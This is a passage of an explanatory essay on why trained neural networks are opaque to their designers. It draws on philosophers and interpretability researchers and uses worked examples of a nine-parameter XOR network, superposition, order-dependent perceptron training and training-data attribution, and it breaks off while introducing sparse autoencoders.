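# Why machine-learning models are opaque to their designers, and how users should treat their outputs

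## What does it mean to call a trained model opaque?

Machine learning is a way to make computer programs without writing out their rules. To catch fraudulent payments, a bank can have a programmer list the warning signs by hand. Or it can collect a few million old payments, each marked as fraudulent or legitimate, and let an automatic procedure adjust a large formula until its answers mostly match the marks. The adjusted formula is a trained model. It may catch more fraud than the programmer's list, but the people who built it usually cannot say why it stopped one payment and let another through. Researchers call such a model opaque, or a black box. The term covers several different problems, and how users should treat a model's output depends on which of them it has.

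### What designers choose

A machine-learning model is a formula that turns an input into an output. The input might be a payment, a photograph or a sentence, which the computer stores as a list of numbers. The formula also contains numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how much each part of the input affects the output and in which direction. With different parameters, the same formula does a different task.

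Most of these models are neural networks. In *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, Boge and Grünke describe the standard kind, which has nodes arranged in layers. Each node takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), usually applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the result on. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and a network with several of them is called deep.

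Training sets the parameters. The designers first write down a loss, a function that measures how far the model's output is from the output they wanted. A computer then works out the gradient g, meaning how steeply the loss would rise if each parameter rose a little, and moves every parameter a small step the other way:

θ′ = θ − ε·g

Here θ stands for all the parameters, and ε, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Usually g is an average over a small batch of examples, and the computer repeats the step many times with new batches. The designers also test the model on inputs that were not in its training data, since a model can match its training examples closely and fail on new ones.

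The designers choose the layout of the network, the examples, the loss and the step size, and the training procedure produces the parameters. OpenAI's researchers write in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that they design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge. Designers do not fully choose the examples either. According to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), leading models now have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, and nobody can exhaustively check the data that went into them.

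### A network with nine parameters

A much smaller network shows what people can and cannot read. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this function "exclusive or". Boge and Grünke use it to explain neural networks, and Cinar and Gaussier's lecture slides, *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)* (2020), reproduce a solution from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville. Besides addition and multiplication, the network needs only the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

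| x1 | x2 | h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) | h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | output = h1 − 2·h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is correct on every row, and the rows cover all four possible inputs, so the network computes "exactly one of the two".

The network has nine parameters. Four weights, all equal to 1, connect the inputs to the hidden nodes h1 and h2, which have biases of 0 and −1. The output node has weights of 1 and −2 and a bias of 0. All nine values are visible, but none has a label. A reader who studies them for a minute will probably conclude that h1 counts how many inputs are on, h2 is active only when both are on, and the output subtracts two from the count in that case. That description is correct, but the reader supplied it. The file that stores the network contains only the nine numbers.

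The textbook's values were picked by hand, but training finds such values differently. Suppose the other eight parameters are already right and stay fixed, but the last weight is −1 when it should be −2. On the input (1, 1), the output is then 2 − 1 = 1, and the right answer is 0. If the loss is the average squared error over the four inputs, it is 1/4, and its gradient with respect to this weight is 1/2. With a learning rate of 1/2, the weight moves from −1 to −1.25, the output on (1, 1) drops to 0.75, and the loss drops to about 0.14. Each further step removes a quarter of the remaining error, so the weight gradually approaches −2. The computer uses only the slope of the loss to make these changes, without ever reasoning that it should subtract two when both inputs are on.

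After training a model with nine parameters and four possible inputs, a person can find a description of what it computes and check it completely. Neither step can be done in the same way for a model with a hundred billion parameters and more possible inputs than anyone could list.

### Opaque to whom, and when?

Philosophers had a vocabulary for opacity before neural networks became as capable as they now are. It comes from the study of computer simulation. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) argues that before the 1940s, no method of automating the steps from a theory to its predictions put any of those steps wholly out of human reach. That changed in the mid-1940s, when scientists began to run Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by repeated random sampling, on electronic computers. Humphreys was answering Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss,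 who held that simulation raises few if any new philosophical problems. He replied that it pushes human beings away from the centre of how knowledge is produced.

Humphreys called a process *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t if and only if X does not know, at t, all the epistemically relevant elements of the process. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. He thought a typical simulation run is essentially opaque to humans, because no person can examine and justify every element of the computation.

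Both definitions describe a relation between a process and a knower, so it makes little sense to ask whether a model is opaque without saying to whom. The nine-parameter network was opaque to most readers a page ago but no longer is. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity depends on the person and the time, and that it comes in degrees. A process can be more opaque to someone as a novice than as an expert, or more opaque to a layman than to an engineer at the same time. If a process is essentially opaque to someone, part of it stays out of reach however much they learn. A further question is whether this limit is particular to human beings, which Boge and Grünke call contingent opacity, or would hold for any knower, which they call fundamental opacity.

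A trained model's opacity depends on which of its elements are "epistemically relevant", and Humphreys let that vary with the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, he remarked, one reader needs a step that another finds trivial. If the relevant elements of a trained model are just the arithmetic, a big network is opaque only because the list of calculations is too long to read in a lifetime. If they include what the calculations amount to, a complete list would not help much. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a glass of water. Someone with a computer that tracked every molecule would have a huge amount of tape, and would still have to work out where in it to find temperature or turbulence. The file with the nine numbers presents the same problem on a much smaller scale.

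Humphreys also attributed opacity to the speed of computation, but Creel's objection in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* seems right. A modern computer does even the simplest sum too fast for anyone to follow, yet a programmer can understand it afterward from the code and the logs. Slowing a large program down would not help either, since checking it line by line could take longer than a human life, and a person who finished might still not see how the steps work together.

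### Secrecy, lack of skill, and mismatch

Humphreys' relation can hold for ordinary reasons. A borrower does not know the relevant elements if the lender keeps its scoring formula private, or if the borrower gets the formula but cannot read it. In a 2016 article, Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity. One is secrecy by a company or a state. They hide systems to protect themselves, and *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) notes in its account of her list that hiding also makes room for deliberate deception. Another source is technical illiteracy, since reading and writing code is a specialist skill.

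Even when nobody is hiding anything and everyone involved is competent, a trained model is opaque because its training doesn't match the way people reason. Training looks for values of a huge number of parameters that make the loss small, while people reason on a far smaller scale and with concepts that mean something to them. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a chapter on AI in medicine, calls this "opacity as cognitive mismatch".

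Only one kind of opacity affects designers in their role as designers: the mismatch between how training selects parameters and how people reason. Training selects parameters for their effect on the loss, regardless of whether a person could interpret them. Designers have the parameter file and can read code, but neither access nor skill turns the parameters into reasons. An engineer who builds on another firm's model may well face secrecy too, but as a customer.

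Burrell argued that each source of opacity needs its own remedy, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies this idea to AI governance. Disclosure laws can address secrecy, and teaching or plain-language documents can address a lack of skill, but neither does much about the mismatch. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* suggests, more hopefully, that systems with a built-in capacity to explain themselves could help with both lack of skill and the mismatch. But for an unskilled user, somebody already has the explanation and only needs to translate it. With the mismatch, nobody has the explanation yet, so the system would have to discover it and could get it wrong.

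According to *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, a blog essay, Burrell never defines opacity itself, and the mismatch she describes is a variant of what Humphreys had in mind. That fits, but secrecy and lack of skill also make a process opaque in Humphreys' weaker sense to people who are denied the information or can't read the code. They don't make it essentially opaque, because those people could be given the information or learn to read code.

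### Algorithm, code and run

Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of skill and asks what a competent person might still not know about a computation. She distinguishes three levels and gives knowledge at each level its own name.

*Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn input into output. Genetic programming can leave designers without this knowledge. A computer generates a large pool of small programs, keeps the ones that do best at a task, swaps and mutates pieces of them, and repeats the process. The winning program may be long and strange, and no person devised its rules. People can also lose track of an algorithm they wrote themselves. Climate models, for example, grow gradually as programmers add separate parts for clouds, oceans, ice and vegetation, and patch the joins with fixes that work for no principled reason.

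*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, once computed the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and got different results. The comparison uncovered coding errors in numerical integration that cosmologists had not known about. They knew which quantity the programs were supposed to compute, but they had missed mistakes in how the code computed it.

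*Run transparency* is knowledge of one particular execution of a program, on one machine and one set of data. When balloons carry telescopes to high altitude, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the measurements, which no study of the algorithm or code would reveal. Errors can also come from the data. Some courts use software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, partly from past arrests. If police arrest people of one race more often for the same conduct, the scores will reflect that bias, and noticing it requires knowing how the data were collected.

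Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others, against Humphreys, who expected a grasp of the program's modular steps to bring a grasp of the algorithm with it. Neural networks are good evidence for her side. They involve two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that results. Designers understand the learning algorithm, having written it. Given the weights and an image, they can also trace the response of every node through to the final answer, at least in a smaller network. What they lack is an account of why the learned algorithm gets the image right and how much each node contributed, so functional transparency is missing although every step is open to view. For the nine-parameter network the account exists, and it fits in a line: count the ones, and take two off if both are there. (The missing knowledge can concern either why an input leads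 to its output, which is inference-opacity, or how the data led to the parameters, which is training-opacity.)

### Understanding a model and believing its output

Opacity concerns whether anyone understands the model. People who complain about black boxes are often also asking whether the model's output is true, and the two questions are easy to confuse.

A user can understand a network completely and still get a wrong answer from it. Suppose someone uses the small network to find out whether *at least* one of two switches is on. When both are on, it returns 0, which is the wrong answer to that question. Because the user can follow every step that led to the 0, the mistake is easy to find.

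According to a March 2026 post on the blog Crooked Timber, physicists used some Monte Carlo simulations even though they were inscrutable in practice. Scientific instruments raised the same issue earlier. Humphreys notes that philosophers have long disputed whether the user of an instrument must know what happens between input and display in order to know that the display shows something real.

Another kind of ignorance falls under neither question. Creel discusses a 1978 model by Ray Fair that predicts the governing party will be re-elected when the economy is strong. Anybody can follow the rule, and the correlation is fairly robust, but political scientists were not satisfied until they knew what explained it. Creel counts this as opacity, but it seems better to say that the model is entirely clear and the missing knowledge is about voters.

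Understanding how a computation works still matters for getting true results, because it is one way of catching errors. In his 2004 book, Humphreys proposed that where opacity cannot be removed, scientists should stop insisting on transparency, treat the computation as a black box and improve it by trial and error. Creel grants that a record of success counts for a lot, but argues that scientists can often verify a computed result only by more computation, and that knowledge of the process then helps them find artifacts, which are results that come from the machinery and not from the thing under study. Her cosmology case partly supports both views. The scientists learned that something was wrong by comparing the outputs of two software packages, which required no understanding of either one. But they had to examine the details of the numerical implementation to bring the packages into final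 agreement.

The importance of understanding a model therefore depends on what other checks a user has. Creel reports that doctors often refuse diagnostic aids that give no reasons, including some that had reduced error. A doctor may have good grounds for refusing if she cannot predict when such an aid will fail. But its lower error rate is still evidence about whether its diagnoses are true, even though it gives no reasons.

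## Why can designers not explain the model they trained?

Designers who cannot explain a neural network may be unable to explain its output from the input (inference-opacity), from the examples it was trained on (training-opacity), or from either. A doctor, by comparison, might explain a diagnosis from the input, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or from past cases, by recalling that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer. Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, defined the two kinds of opacity to ask which properties of a network produce them, a question he thought few people had asked.

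He found five properties that people blame for this opacity. Networks are big. They are continuous, meaning they work with graded quantities rather than yes-or-no categories. They are nonlinear, so the output is more than a weighted sum of the inputs. They are "instrumental", his word for the fact that nobody gives the numbers in the hidden layers a meaning. And they are trained incrementally, on one small batch of examples after another.

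### Adding one property at a time

To test whether one of these properties makes a model opaque, Søgaard adds it to a model that everyone can follow. If the model becomes opaque, that property is sufficient for opacity. He points out that removing a property from an opaque network to see whether it becomes clear could mislead, because other properties may keep it opaque. If a book is hard because of both its subject and its long sentences, shortening the sentences will leave it hard, even though they contributed to the difficulty.

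He starts with decision trees and Naive Bayes classifiers, because small versions of both are easy to work through by hand. A decision tree is a set of nested if-else questions. His example tree puts red cylinders and blue boxes in class 1, and red boxes and blue cylinders in class 0. This is the "exactly one" function of the nine-parameter network, with "red" and "box" as the inputs. A Naive Bayes classifier starts with the probability of each class and multiplies it by how often each observed property occurs in that class, as if the properties were independent.

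Size makes models opaque. If a Naive Bayes classifier labels a 50-word film review favourable, a person can explain that four positive words outweighed two negative ones. For a 5,000-word review, the explanation would have to compare 400 positive words with 200 negative ones, which is too many to keep in mind. A decision tree with a million nested questions is also too large to follow. But a large Naive Bayes model is not training-opaque, because each of its numbers is a frequency that anyone with the data can recompute by counting.

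Continuity and nonlinearity need no experiment because the starting models already have them. A small Naive Bayes classifier uses probabilities, which are continuous, and a small decision tree is nonlinear. Søgaard adds that people deal with the most common nonlinear function in neural networks whenever they deal with a tax threshold. He also chains two threshold functions. The first turns x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise leaves it alone. The second takes that result, multiplies it by 4 and adds 3 if it is above 15, and otherwise leaves it alone. A reader can work out that the chain returns x up to 15, 4x + 3 above 15 and up to 30, and 12x + 19 above 30.

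He responds on instrumentality that a hidden node is a kind of shorthand. Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is itself volume times density, but including mass doesn't make the formula for momentum harder to follow. Likewise, a small tree remains clear with one such compound quantity in it.

Training a network incrementally makes no difference to its inference-opacity. One network could reach its parameters after many thousands of examples, and another could get exactly the same parameters by a lucky random draw, without seeing any data. A person could explain why inputs lead to outputs equally well for both. The training history does matter for training-opacity, at least when the outcome depends on the order of the examples.

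| Property added to a small, clear model | Is it enough for inference-opacity? | Is it enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuity | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Instrumentality | No | No |
| Incremental training that depends on order | No | Yes |

Søgaard goes on to propose a bold hypothesis, that no small model is inference-opaque.

Søgaard's result about size needs a qualification. Take a linear model with a million weights, one for each pixel of a photograph, and let every weight equal one millionth. An expert who opens the file can see at once that the model computes average brightness. It is as big as many opaque models, yet it is transparent. The film-review classifier is opaque because it has many parameters and nobody can summarize them briefly. Søgaard makes a similar point when he says that some problems have no sparse solution, meaning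 none that relies on only a few of the inputs. On this reading, "size" is the length of the shortest adequate description of the model, and the number of parameters is only an upper limit on it.

### Do the properties act together?

One objection is that the test adds these properties one at a time, while a real network has them all at once. Søgaard replies that many networks lack at least one of the properties, since some have binary weights and others have no nonlinear functions. Other learning methods also combine several of the properties. Online random forests, which grow many decision trees as data arrive and combine their predictions by voting, are both instrumental and incremental, and a small one is still easy to read. He also has not found any small model in the literature that is inference-opaque, however it was built.

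These replies are good evidence about small models, but they don't show that the other properties are harmless in a large one. In a linear model of any size, each input has a weight that gives its effect on the output, whatever the other inputs are. In the "exactly one" network, switching on the first input raises the output by 1 if the second is off and lowers it by 1 if the second is on, so no single number describes the first input's effect. Nonlinearity therefore prevents people from learning a large model one piece at a time, although they can still understand a nonlinear model small enough to take in whole.

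In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, the philosopher John Zerilli (2022) calls a system fathomable if a person can contemplate the whole of it at once and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A large linear model is not fathomable, but he counts it as intelligible because a person can still inspect it part by part. Deep networks are neither fathomable nor intelligible, but merely tractable, which means that every operation is explicit and computable. He thinks their opacity differs in kind from that of a large linear model and is in a sense an "in-principle opacity".

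Søgaard objects that linearity cannot be what separates intelligible models from opaque ones. For example, a small Naive Bayes model could be given the rule "report *confident* if the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and otherwise *not confident*". The rule is nonlinear, but a child could use it. Zerilli's own classification supports the objection, since he lists random forests and boosted decision trees, which are also nonlinear, as intelligible.

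A better dividing line is probably how much of the model a person must take into account to explain one case. A balanced decision tree with a million endpoints reaches any one of them after about twenty yes-or-no questions, because twenty doublings make just over a million. An expert can't say what such a tree does in general, so it is inference-opaque by Søgaard's definition, but she can explain any single verdict by listing twenty answers. In a densely connected network, an input normally passes through a large share of the weights, so there is no similarly short list. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore differ a good deal in how much an expert can say about them. This is a difference of degree, not Zerilli's difference in kind. His argument for "in principle" is in fact that disentangling the effects of many interacting inputs is *practically* impossible.

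He also takes an argument from David Marr, who studied vision computationally. In the 1970s Marr separated phenomena that can be explained by systematically analysing the task from those produced by many simultaneous processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description". If a trained network were of the second kind, there would be no summary of it, and the designers could hardly be blamed for not having one. But someone would have to establish this for each network, and it is false of the nine-parameter network, which a one-line rule describes completely.

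### What the model picked up from the data

Florian Boge thinks that complexity is only half of the problem, because deep learning is opaque in two ways. "How-opacity" concerns how training changes the function that the network computes, and he regards it as continuous with the familiar opacity of computer simulations. "What-opacity" concerns what the network learned, meaning the features of the data that drive its success. He claims that simulations and other scientific models have nothing like it. A simulation starts from scientists' concepts of the thing they simulate, while a network starts from data, and any connection to the mechanisms behind the data has to come afterwards.

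To show that the two dimensions are independent, Boge looks for research that reduces one and leaves the other alone. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked how much information each hidden layer carried about the input and the desired output during training. They reported that networks first gain information about the output and then shed information about the input. Other researchers later found that this depends heavily on which nonlinear functions the network uses. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's study suits Boge's argument because its inputs were dots on a sphere that could stand for almost anything, so it was about how networks learn and not what the data meant.

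His other case comes from particle physics. In 2018, Chang and colleagues trained networks to pick out simulated events involving a hypothetical particle. They then reweighted the data so that one physical quantity had a flat distribution and carried no information, and measured how much performance fell. In one version of the theory, the network could no longer tell signal from background once they flattened the particle's mass. In another version, it still could to some extent, until they also flattened a quantity related to the angles at which particles fly apart. The physicists learned which quantities the network had relied on without looking at its weights or how training had changed them.

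Søgaard doubts that what-opacity is unique to neural networks, and says that his own distinction matches Boge's only loosely. The disagreement depends on what counts as saying why an input leads to an output. Suppose training produced a tiny model that takes a particle's energy E and momentum p and returns E² − p². A physicist would recognise the output as the square of the particle's mass, in units where the speed of light is 1. A reader without the concept of mass could calculate every output without knowing what it represents. If following the arithmetic is enough for saying why, the model is transparent to both readers and Søgaard's hypothesis about small models holds. But if saying why requires the concept, a small model can be opaque to someone who lacks it.

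It seems better to keep Søgaard's definition and treat the missing concept as ignorance about particles as much as about the model, like the missing knowledge of voters in Fair's election rule. Still, Boge has identified a problem that a shorter description would not solve. In 2014 Baldi and colleagues gave deep networks only low-level measurements of simulated collisions. The networks did nearly as well as when they also received quantities that physicists had constructed, such as reconstructed masses, while the other methods in the comparison did much worse without them. The researchers concluded that the networks had found these quantities on their own, which they could do only because they already had the quantities to compare with. Boge worries about exploratory work, where a network may respond to a pattern physicists have no concept for yet.

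### Neurons that respond to several things

A designer who wants to know what a network learned might inspect its hidden nodes, usually called neurons, to see what each one responds to. This sometimes works. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which many early-layer neurons detect a recognisable feature such as a curve. The paper reports that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

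Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took a network that recognizes handwritten digits and collected the images that made a given hidden unit respond most strongly. The images usually had something in common. For one unit it was a round stroke at the bottom, and for another it was either a round stroke at the top or a straight stroke at the bottom. But images collected the same way for random combinations of units had just as much in common. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the layer as a whole, not in its individual units. The evidence is informal, since people judged the similarity by eye and looked only at the strongest responses, but it is a reason to distrust a label given to a neuron on the basis of the few images that activate it most.

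One explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must record which of three features, A, B and C, are present. Each feature gets a direction in the plane, and the layer adds the directions of the features that are present. Three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles, so let them be 120 degrees apart: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer reads A by multiplying the stored pair by A's direction, number by number, and adding the products. It can then apply a ReLU, which turns negative results into 0.

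| Features present | What the two neurons hold | Reading of A | After ReLU | Correct value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The reading is right when at most one feature is present, and also when B and C occur without A. It is half the correct value when A occurs with B, and when all three occur, the layer holds the same numbers as when none is present. How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If the features occur independently and each is present half the time, two or more occur together in half of all cases. If each is present one time in a hundred, two or more occur together about three times in ten thousand. Anyone who inspects the neurons one by one will be puzzled,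 because the first responds to all three features and the second goes up for B and down for C.

A network can learn to store more features than it has dimensions without being told to. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it, with a loss that counted errors on some features more heavily than on others. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity, the share of cases in which a feature is absent. When features were always present, the network gave the two most heavily weighted ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

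The ReLU makes the difference, as the triangle shows. Suppose exactly one of the three features is present at full strength, all three matter equally and there are no biases. In the loss that Elhage and colleagues analyse, leaving C out adds 1. If a purely linear network stores all three features at 120 degrees, each feature's effect on each other feature adds the square of their overlap, 0.25. The six effects total 1.5, so the loss is lower if the network leaves C out. A ReLU turns every one of those negative overlaps into 0, so storing all three adds nothing to the loss. Gradient descent, which follows the slope of the loss, will tend to produce overlapping features whenever features are rare enough.

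### Is superposition more than an effect of size?

According to *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics (2026)*, a language model must represent 32,000 to 256,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and millions of abstract concepts in hidden states of only a few thousand dimensions. Making the model wider does not obviously end the crowding. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, doubling the number of hidden dimensions doubled the number of features stored. Greater width does improve accuracy. In the toy model of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), when superposition (storing more features than there are dimensions) is strong, the loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the width. Superposition therefore depends on the ratio of features worth storing to dimensions available, so it can occur in a network with two neurons as well as in one with thousands.

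Superposition alone does not make a model opaque by Søgaard's test, though, since the two-neuron layer has it and the table above explains that layer completely. Without superposition, a designer could in principle label every neuron in a large model and get a very long but readable list. But superposition would make those labels mixtures of features, so she would first have to find the directions that stand for single features.

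Polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, are not always caused by superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, stress that rotating the feature directions away from the neurons' axes is enough. For example, two features in a layer of two neurons can have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each neuron then responds to both features, but a later layer can still read each feature exactly because the directions are at right angles. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues that neurons can become polysemantic in training even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Barez, Wu and colleagues conclude that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, since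 observing polysemantic neurons does not reveal their cause.

Some of the evidence for polysemantic neurons is weak. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) identified the 30% of neurons in the language model GPT-2 that were most active on favourable film reviews and the 30% most active on unfavourable ones, and found that the two groups shared more than 60% of their members. That is well above the 30% or so expected by chance, but favourable and unfavourable film reviews are nearly the same kind of text. A neuron that responds to talk of actors and plots would appear in both groups and could still have a single meaning.

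Overlap can also carry information. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference, where unrelated features share space, from structural interference, where features share space because they are related in the data. Its example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors overlap with one another, heads and tails overlap with each other, and the two groups are at right angles. A list of the five as separate directions would not show that rock, paper and scissors belong to one game. If this is common in real models, even a complete list of features would leave out part of what the network learned.

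Superposition is also partly a result of design. Barez and colleagues attribute it to architectures that permit it, and report work on networks trained to keep their weights or activations mostly zero, so that fewer neurons help represent each feature. A designer who uses an ordinary architecture therefore gets a hidden layer that is hard to read, usually without having chosen that.

### The same examples in a different order

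Incremental training produces opacity even in models with two parameters. A perceptron, one of the earliest learning machines, shows this with two training examples. It multiplies two inputs by two weights, adds the products, and outputs "positive" only if the sum is above 0. It has no bias, and both weights start at 0. It changes its weights only after a mistake. When it misclassifies a positive example, it adds each input to the matching weight. The training examples are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and both are positive.

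| Order of examples | Weights after the first | Sum for the second | Final weights | Sum for the new case (−1, 2) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), then (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1, so no change | (1, 0) | −1 | Negative |
| (1, 1), then (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1, so no change | (1, 1) | 1 | Positive |

Both models classify both training examples correctly, so further passes through the data would change nothing. They disagree about (−1, 2), which the first model rejects because (1, 0) happened to come first in training. Nobody could discover this from the final weights and the training data without also knowing the order. Søgaard notes that training batches usually arrive in random order, and that people often either do not store this order or delete it after training.

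Incremental training does not always have this effect. When training adjusted only the last weight of the "exactly one" network, the loss had a single lowest point, so the order of the examples could change how quickly training reached that point but not the final weight. Søgaard mentions ID5R, which builds a decision tree one example at a time and guarantees the same tree for every order. Neural networks usually have no such guarantee, because the loss has many low points and the one training reaches depends on the path it takes.

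### Models that fit equally well and disagree

The two perceptrons are not unusual. Any pair of weights classifies both training examples correctly as long as the first weight is positive and the sum of the two is positive. Plotted on a plane with one weight on each axis, these pairs fill a wedge of 135 degrees. They classify the new case (−1, 2) as positive when the second weight is more than half the first, which covers about 63 of the 135 degrees, and as negative across the remaining 72. The training data therefore leave the classification almost evenly open, and the result depends on the starting weights, the order of the examples, or the update rule.

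Adding more training examples narrows the range of models that fit them, and testing models on further cases limits how much they can differ. When two models give different answers to the same question, at least one is wrong, so if each errs on 5% of cases, they can disagree on at most 10%. For a bank that screens a million payments, up to 100,000 verdicts could still depend on which of two equally accurate models the bank happened to train. The limit also holds only for cases drawn from the same population as the test cases, not for new kinds of cases.

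In their digit-reading experiments, Szegedy and colleagues trained one network with two hidden layers of 100 units and another with two layers of 200. The networks had similar test errors, 1.64% and 1.54%. The researchers then searched for the smallest change to each image that would make the smaller network misread it, and they found a slight change that worked for every image. The larger network misread only 6.6% of the altered images, so the two networks gave different answers on at least 93% of them. This is a worst case, because the researchers aimed the changes at one network, and the networks differed in size as well as in their random start. But it shows that two networks with good test scores can still disagree widely on unusual inputs.

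A trained model is also harder to explain when other models are equally accurate. Suppose a designer can explain why the data make the weights (1, 0) a good choice. Her explanation would also have to cover the equally accurate weights (1, 1), and it could not explain why she ended up with one rather than the other.

### Tracing an output back to its training data

The survey by Barez and colleagues covers four approaches to finding which training examples contributed to a particular output. The approaches compute different things, and the perceptron illustrates the results each can give. In the run that began with (1, 0), that example determined both weights, and (1, 1) changed nothing.

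The simplest approach is to search for matching text. OLMoTrace looks for stretches of a model's output that occur word for word in its training data. A match helps when someone suspects copying or wants to check a quotation, but it proves only that the passage was in the training data, not that it had any effect. The example (1, 1), for instance, was in the perceptron's training data but had no effect on the trained model. A missing match proves little, since an example can affect an output without sharing any of its words. Only someone who has the training data can run the search.

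Gradient-based methods estimate how the parameters would respond if one example counted for slightly more or less. For a model at the lowest point of its average loss, removing one of N examples shifts the parameters by approximately

Δθ ≈ (1/N) · H⁻¹ · g

where g is the gradient of the loss on that example and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which records how steeply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of some output gives the estimated effect on that output. For a model with a billion parameters, H has a billion times a billion entries, so researchers replace it with approximations, and Barez and colleagues name computing time and memory as bottlenecks.

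The perceptron shows a deeper limit of the method. If its loss is how far a sum falls on the wrong side of 0, then at the final weights (1, 0) both examples are on the right side and have gradients of 0, so the method estimates that neither had any influence. (H is also 0, so one has to add a small constant to invert it, but the estimate stays at 0.) Yet if the example (1, 0) had been missing from the start, the weights would have been (1, 1) and the verdict on (−1, 2) would have changed. Training a network seldom brings the gradient of every example to exactly 0, so the failure is usually milder. But the estimate still covers only small changes around the point where training ended, so it does not show what a different training run would have produced.

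A more direct approach is to retrain the model. The survey calls such methods retraining-based estimates and lists datamodels, which predict an output from the set of examples included in training, and TRAK. They address the question designers most often have, which is what the model would have done without certain data. But the answer is an average over runs, so it describes the training procedure rather than one trained model. When the perceptron is trained in both orders, leaving out (1, 0) changes the verdict on (−1, 2) in one order but not the other, and the same holds for (1, 1). Averaging gives the two examples equal credit, although in each run the verdict depended on only one of them. Søgaard raises this difficulty for networks in general. Two networks with different random starts will respond to different examples, even when they see the same data in the same order, because the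 examples that cause a loss depend on the network's state. He calls such attributions generally unreliable and hard to evaluate.

TracIn adds up how much the training steps taken on one example changed the output for another. For the perceptron, this gives the right answer. The step on (1, 0) changed the sum for (−1, 2) by −1, and (1, 1) never caused a step. For a network, designers must have saved the parameters at various points during training, and the method has to estimate what happened between those points.

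A complete record of training would remove the guesswork, and for two examples and two weights it fits in a table. With a million parameters and a million batches, the record would contain a trillion updates. Søgaard also counts the interactions between parameters at each step, which brings the total to a billion billion. Designers could store part of the record and search it for particular events, but no one could read it all, so they would have to summarize it, just as they have to summarize the finished network.

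## What can researchers recover by looking inside a model?

Researchers can record a trained network's activations, the numbers its nodes produce for a given input, and change them to see how the output changes. Mechanistic interpretability is the effort to turn such measurements into a description of the algorithm the network runs. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) that most research covers only part of that goal. For instance, one project finds a feature, and another isolates the part of a network that performs one task.

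### Separating overlapping features

Individual neurons are hard to label when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Researchers often deal with this by training a second, simpler network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the network they want to understand. Its encoder takes a layer's activations h and computes a strength z for every entry in a long list of candidate features:

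z = ReLU(W·h + b)

Its decoder has a direction d for each feature, and tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the directions, each multiplied by its strength:

ĥ = z₁·d₁ + z₂·d₂ + …

Training adjusts W, b and the directions to make this loss small:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the strengths. Researchers usually fix the length of the directions, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller, without changing the reconstruction.

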